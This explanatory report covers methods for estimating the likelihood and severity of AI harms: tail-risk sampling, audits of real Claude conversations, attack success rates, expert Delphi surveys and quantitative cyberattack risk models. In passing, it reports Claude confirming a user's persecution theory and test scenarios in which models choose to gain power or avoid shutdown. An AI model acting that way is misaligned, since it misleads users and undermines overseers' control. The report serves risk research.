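The method has been shown to be accurate only for moderate increases in scale and familiar kinds of query. The largest increase in the experiments was about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. The experiments also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model, so a forecast based on last month's queries may be too low.

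Measuring each elicitation probability directly can take thousands of repetitions of the same question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces that number with *importance sampling*. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make a less safe version, collect answers from it, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the altered one to give each of them. The estimate for the original model is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000.

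The researchers report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about that size. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. The method depends on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original. If the original gives a kind of harmful answer that the altered model rarely gives, the estimate will probably be too low. The method also estimates the probability for one query at a time, so a developer still needs to know how often people send such queries.

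### Rates in real use

AI companies can check real conversations instead of guessing what users will ask. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, using an automated tool that protects users' privacy. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that went against their values. The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, such as when Claude confirmed a user's elaborate theory of persecution, and it occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

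These frequencies have a clear denominator and measure a harm that incident databases hardly record. The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. A funder could use that difference to choose which conversations to study first.

But the figures measure potential rather than actual harm. Privacy rules limited the researchers to single conversations, so they usually could not see what a user did next. They did find some cases of actual harm, including people who regretted sending messages Claude had written. This count is a minimum, since most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot.

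Classifier errors matter a great deal at such low rates. If a tool catches a share s of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless conversations, then

true rate = (flagged rate − f)/(s − f).

Suppose a monitoring tool flags one conversation in 1,000, catches 80% of real cases, and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 2,000. The true rate is then about one in 1,600. If the tool instead wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, every flag could be a mistake and the true rate could be zero. A tool that is right about 99.9% of harmless conversations therefore isn't accurate enough to measure a rate of one in 1,000. A hazard list that includes such a rate should also give the tool's error rates.

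Rates also depend on whether they are counted per conversation or per user. Someone who has 200 conversations a year, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of a severe problem, has an 18% chance of at least one. If the problems are concentrated among a few vulnerable users, their chance is far higher and most people's is far lower. Anthropic's rate is per conversation, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figure for signs of suicidal planning, which is per user per week.

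In a separate sample of conversations on which users chose to give feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. The rise could reflect changes in Claude, in how much people trust AI, or in who gives feedback. Users rated the conversations with these problems more favorably than average, so a company that relied on ratings to find harm would tend to miss them.

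### Why an attack success rate is not a likelihood of harm

Red-teaming measures how often a model breaks its rules on prompts chosen by testers, which may differ from how often it causes harm in use. If 60 of 200 attack prompts get the model to break its rules, the *attack success rate* is 30%. But the testers may have kept prompts that worked on earlier models, or used software to search for wording that no user would think of. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find failures too rare to come up in practice and can miss others that do.

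The rate also depends on how many tries the testers allow. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. Two teams that allow different numbers of tries could therefore test the same model with the same prompts and both correctly report very different rates.

Three further quantities separate a successful attack from a harm: how many people attempt it, whether they can get access to the model without being blocked, and what happens after they get an answer. The formula that Srivastava and Sah propose for expected loss makes the gap clear:

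expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × expected severity.

A red-team test gives some information about the first term only. The second depends heavily on the system around the model. Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because faulty software placed orders automatically. They estimate that human approval of unusual orders and a quick way to halt trading would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, even with the software just as likely to fail. They assume a 15% chance that a failure would get past those controls, but similar controls can also reduce the expected loss from an AI agent that can spend money or delete files.

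Attack success rates are still useful. One successful attack proves that a model can fail, and running the same prompts before and after a fix shows whether the fix worked. A company could also get closer to the likelihood of harm by counting how often each kind of attack appears in real traffic and weighting the test results by those frequencies, though it would still need a model of what attackers do with the answers.

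### Which hazards can be counted

Counting incidents can show how often a hazard occurs if the hazard has many similar opportunities to occur, leaves recognisable evidence each time, and happens often enough to appear in an affordable sample. Only some hazards on a typical list meet these conditions.

| Hazard | What someone can count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | Wrong answers per answer checked | Whether anyone relied on them |
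| Unequal performance across groups | Error rates for each group on the same task | Effects on people's lives over several years |
| Privacy leaks | Leaks per test prompt or conversation | Leaks that the detection software does not recognise |
| Loss of human agency | Warning signs per conversation | What users do afterwards, and changes over months |
| Fraud and cyberattacks | Attempts on one company's service | Attempts that use other models, and how many succeed |
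| Job losses and inequality | Changes in employment and pay | What would have happened without AI |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Harmful choices in test scenarios | Whether the model acts the same way outside tests |

The first three rows are the easiest to measure, and a hazard list could include a frequency for each, with the model, the date and the kind of use. For the last row, Jones and colleagues forecast fairly accurately how often Claude would choose to gain power or avoid a shutdown in multiple-choice questions, but choosing such an answer is very different from taking control of anything.

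There is no large set of trials from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The only record is the number of years without a catastrophe, which is about four since ChatGPT's release. If p is the annual probability, solving (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 53%, which is higher than almost anyone's estimate. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the AI systems would have to stay the same throughout.

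## Expert surveys and quantitative risk models

Many listed hazards have no usable count of past incidents, so any estimate of their likelihood has to rely at least partly on expert judgement. A survey can collect judgements on a whole list within months. A quantitative risk model takes longer because it splits a single scenario into steps and estimates each one, but readers can see how the final number was calculated.

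### The 2026 Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

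For each risk, panel members spread 100 points across five levels of severity to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. Someone who expected steady, moderate damage might put 90 points on the middle level, while someone who expected either very little harm or a great deal might split the points between the lowest and highest levels. Members rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

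The study defined each level for ten kinds of harm. The definitions for two of them were:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
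| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion |

Panel members rated each risk twice. The first time, they assumed "business as usual", with no new measures aimed at AI. The second time, they assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual were:

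| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

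"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do damage. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception or weapon design, that could lead to mass harm through misuse, an accident or an AI system's own goals. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under either heading.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Assuming pragmatic measures, it lowered every estimate, but none fell below 5%. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%.

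### Using the results to set priorities

The severity scores are nearly useless for choosing among the top five risks, because they differ by only 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. They are also calculated as if the levels were evenly spaced, as FMEA scores are. Suppose one risk has a 60% chance of substantial harm and a 40% chance of severe harm, and another has a 40% chance of negligible harm and a 60% chance of catastrophe. Both average 3.4, but most funders would prioritize the second.

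The risks are easier to tell apart by their estimated probabilities of catastrophe. The estimate for dangerous capabilities is 1.7 times the one for false information. If the two sets of raters were separate samples, this gap would be about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance in which experts took part. Chance could explain the gaps among the other four risks.

Ranking the risks by their estimated chance of catastrophe would also change the top five, which includes false information but not AI that pursues its own goals. Pragmatic measures cut the estimate for AI that pursues its own goals by 8 percentage points to 9%, so the estimate without them was about 17%, which is higher than the figure for false information.

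These probabilities depend on a broad definition of catastrophe. The scale puts a loss of $100 billion on the same level as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. One panel member's comment on discrimination uses $20 billion a year as a benchmark, which suggests that this person totaled losses over five years. Worldwide losses of $20 billion a year would be serious, but few people would call them a catastrophe. The team had raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some harms exceeded that amount. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level.

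MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for the public, says that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That comparison is shaky because regulators who set limits for dams, for example, have sudden disasters in mind. In the paper, Saeri and colleagues say that 10% is a reference level for comparing the risks, not an objective threshold, and that the estimates are a summary of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

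The answer format may have pushed up the lowest probabilities. People tend to divide probability too evenly among the categories they see, and an equal split over five levels would give catastrophe 20%. If someone's knowledge supports 1% but this bias pulls their answer a quarter of the way towards an equal split, they would answer about 6%. The bias could partly explain why no risk fell below 5%, though the study had no comparison group to test this.

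The choice of raters probably raised the estimates too. The team invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves through a public form. People who find AI risk alarming are more likely to study it and to spend three rounds answering questions about it. Equal exaggeration by specialists in every subject would not change the ranking, but each risk had its own set of raters, so the ranking would be wrong if weapons specialists, say, exaggerated more than privacy specialists.

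A separate question avoided this problem by asking everyone to choose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of the panel, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of the panel would have chosen each one.

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only 20th by severity, possibly because of how the study measured severity. The study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale covers either. A funder who used only the severity ranking would put overreliance near the bottom and might underestimate its harm.

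Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was. The difference between their two scenarios is a rough indication: with pragmatic measures, estimates were about 10 percentage points lower for competitive dynamics and 7 lower for power centralisation. But the team deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so panel members may have imagined different policies, and risks with higher starting estimates had more room to fall. The drop also reflects what policies and safeguards in general might achieve, while a research funder needs to know what research would add.

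### Harm that would happen without AI

Slattery (2026) announced the study online in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*. In a comment on the post, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. Grilo suggested that if the answer is "not much", AI may have become associated with the risks because people are building it into almost everything, without having increased them.

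How much risk AI adds matters for research priorities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by 2030 is 21% with AI and 15% without it. Work that stopped all misuse of AI would reduce the chance by only 6 percentage points. If the chance without AI were 1%, the same work would reduce the risk by 20 points. A panel member who estimated the chance of catastrophe in a world with AI would give 21% in both cases.

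At least one panel member asked whether "harm" in the survey meant absolute harm or harm compared with a world without AI. The expert gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function for certain groups of patients, who then wait longer for transplants and are more likely to die. The most accurate alternative is an expensive blood test, which those patients' insurance might not cover, so the harm from the formula depends on what would replace it.

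### Forecasting tournaments and calibration

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities for AI catastrophes. Participants give probabilities for questions with fixed resolution rules, and the organisers can score them as the answers arrive. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, while their own panel gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone.

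Different definitions of catastrophe could explain much of the gap. A catastrophe in the tournaments meant about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold of one million. If the chance of a disaster fell in proportion to its size, a 21.5% chance of a million deaths would correspond to about a 0.03% chance of 800 million, well within the tournament range. The two sets of estimates could therefore agree, but nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow that pattern, and the panel's figure also includes financial and political harm.

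The team also reports that its results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, citing a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The study's own thresholds are 1 million deaths and $100 billion in losses, so this agreement is weak support for its results.

Specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than *superforecasters* (people with unusually good forecasting records) do. This is some reason to think the Delphi estimates are too high, although skill at forecasting ordinary events may not carry over to catastrophes.

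Checking whether the Delphi panel was well calibrated will be hard even in 2030. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe and the other six each have at least a 5% chance, the expected number of risks that lead to one is at least 2.1. If the risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe would be at most 11%, so five years without one would count strongly against the panel's estimates.

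But the risks overlap. A single epidemic started with an AI-designed virus could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. If every catastrophe fell under several headings, the chance of having none could be as high as 78.5%, and five years without one would be little evidence for or against the panel's estimates. The panel was not asked to estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. Some of the study's definitions, such as a "global breakdown of truth and trust", would also leave people arguing about whether the catastrophe had happened.

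### A survey of research priorities

Funders choose among research projects rather than hazards, so O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about research directly. From December 2024 to March 2025, 53 experts rated areas they knew about, chosen from 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security.

They rated each area from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed with two statements. The one for importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The one for tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the averages:

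promise = average importance × average tractability.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
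| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The order at the top depends on very few people. If one of the three experts who rated the importance of forecasting abilities had chosen 4 instead of 5, its score would have dropped to 19.83 and its rank to third. Oversight of agents and the detection of hidden abilities score slightly lower but have many more raters, so they are safer choices for a funder who relies on this survey.

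The promise score accounts for tractability, unlike a ranking by importance alone. But a rating of 5 measures how strongly respondents agree, not how much harm the work would prevent, so an area that could prevent 200 deaths and one that could prevent human extinction might both get the top rating for importance. The survey also left out neglectedness, so a high score could go to an area that is already well funded.

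The tractability ratings apply to one size of grant. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and what they can do with it, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that security problems like this need larger, multi-year programmes. A government with $500 million to spend could therefore rank priorities differently from a foundation with $10 million.

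Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. This is encouraging, but they were rating fields they knew well and often worked in. The survey also can't fill the gap that the Delphi study left on tractability, because it covered only technical work on AI models and their immediate surroundings and left out power centralisation and unemployment.

### Building a quantitative risk model

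In surveys like these, experts judge a whole risk or field at once. A quantitative risk model calculates the total from many smaller judgements. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. The most detailed covers criminals who break into a small company's computers, steal and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom.

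The method has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** The researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack, then picked nine combinations that were realistic, historically common and likely to change with AI.
2. **Split each scenario into parts.** The parts are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of getting through each stage, such as gaining access, spreading through the network and encrypting the data.
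3. **Estimate a baseline without AI.** The estimates came from past attacks, company and police reports, and a specialist's review.
4. **Choose indicators of AI ability.** The models use two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or fix.
5. **Ask how ability changes each part.** Nine security experts took a benchmark task and supposed that it was the hardest one an AI model could solve. They then estimated, for example, how likely criminals with that model would be to gain access. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. After a discussion, they answered again.
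6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws a value for every part from one expert's ranges, calculates the total damage, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. The results form a distribution of expected annual damage.

The ransomware model needed 50 estimates from each expert, one for each of ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability. An example with invented figures shows how the estimates combine.

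| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per group each year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 times |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 times |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 times |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $238 million | 2.4 times |

No part grows by more than half, but the total more than doubles. The baseline also answers Grilo's question for this scenario, since AI is responsible for $138 million of the $238 million in damage.

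A *Bayesian network* links the parts. This is a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it, in this case from the benchmark scores to the parts of the attack. If a new AI model solves harder tasks, an analyst can enter its scores and recalculate the damage without consulting the experts again.

The network leaves out some links. For instance, more criminals would probably attempt an attack that had become easier, but the models estimate the number of attackers separately from the chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper, also explains that the experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about average values, not the full spread of possible outcomes. If a few attacks do most of the damage, the total is probably too low, so the paper recommends modelling extreme losses separately.

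### What the cyberattack models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It rose again for a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task. None of the four parts explained most of the increase across all the scenarios. AI sometimes increased damage mainly by making attacks more common and sometimes by making them more likely to succeed. A defender who read only the list entry "AI-assisted cyberattacks" would not know which of these to prepare for.

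The human experts worked on only the ransomware model for small companies. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to play five different security experts, and had one human specialist check for implausible answers. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within about 15 percentage points of the humans', but their figures for quantities such as attackers and damage were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as high. The results for the other eight models could therefore be far too low.

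In the two remaining scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. This is probably due in part to how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the models calculate the average from a lowest value a, a best guess m and a highest value b:

average = (a + 4m + b)/6.

Suppose the baseline has a lowest value of 0.5, a best guess of 1 and a highest value of 13.5, which gives an average of 3. A simulated expert raises the best guess to 1.2 but narrows the range to between 0.6 and 2.4. The average falls to 1.3, although the expert thinks AI helps the attacker.

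The choice of benchmarks is another weakness. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase with 2025's AI, but neither benchmark tests whether a model can write a convincing phishing message. The estimate therefore depends on using hacking tasks to guess how well the model would deceive people.

Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates for the best AI of October 2025 are also out of date, because AI has improved a great deal since then. The models are more useful for choosing what to study next. They identify steps that AI must get better at before an attack can succeed, and the large disagreements about the number of attackers and the amount of damage suggest where better data would help most.

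### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The cyberattack models cover a few scenarios in detail, and these tend to be ones with precedents. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) aims for broad coverage. Probabilistic risk assessment is an established method in the nuclear and space industries. Engineers trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, such as damage to a reactor's core, and estimate the probability and consequences of each sequence.

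The method needs changes for AI because engineers cannot divide an AI model into parts that, like pumps and valves, have known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues start from four aspects of a system: what it can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. Assessors divide each aspect into narrower ones until they reach specific hazards. They can use existing lists, including the MIT AI Risk Repository, to fill in the lowest level.

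The assessors then take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, and hold the others fixed. For example, an AI model might know a lot about computer security but only be able to write text. If it could also run programs, it could use that knowledge to carry out an attack. A test of its knowledge alone would miss this hazard. The assessors also look for both ordinary errors and harms caused by the system doing something too well.

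For each hazard, assessors trace a path from the system to the people it could harm, including ways the harm could spread or grow. They choose severity and likelihood bands and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The bands and recorded evidence provide much of what a hazard list usually lacks, and the recorded assumptions let another assessor see which one to challenge.

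The bands typically span a factor of ten or more, because precise probabilities would suggest knowledge that nobody has. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the framework estimates the likelihood of a misuse scenario as

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 10% and 2% gives 0.1%. If the assessors know each value only to within a factor of ten, the lowest and highest possible products differ by a factor of 1,000. This precision is enough to distinguish a likely harm from an extremely unlikely one, but not to rank two catastrophes with similar estimates.

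Wisakanto and colleagues accept less precision to cover more hazards, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a sensible starting point for a funder with a long list. The funder could then use a detailed model, like the one for ransomware, for the few hazards where a better estimate might change the decision.

### Checks against outcomes

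The cyberattack method has passed some tests of whether its estimates are reasonable. In one, the researchers secretly changed three of the 12 baseline probabilities that a security expert was reviewing, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that computer security specialists can spot bad inputs. However, the test involved only one person and did not compare the model's total with real losses.

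*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that there is too little data on harm caused by AI to validate such models easily, but points out that people can at least see when a numerical prediction fails. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly losses stay flat, someone should review the model. But flat losses could also mean that defenders had improved, perhaps by using AI themselves. Checking the model's parts separately would be more informative. Security companies could compare the predicted number of attacks, and the share that succeed at each stage, with what they see among their customers each year.

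Estimates for catastrophes are much harder to check, because even ten years without one would barely favour an annual probability of 0.1% over one of 1%. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how common attacks can be. But AI gave attackers little help during those years, so the limit may not hold for the models they can use now.
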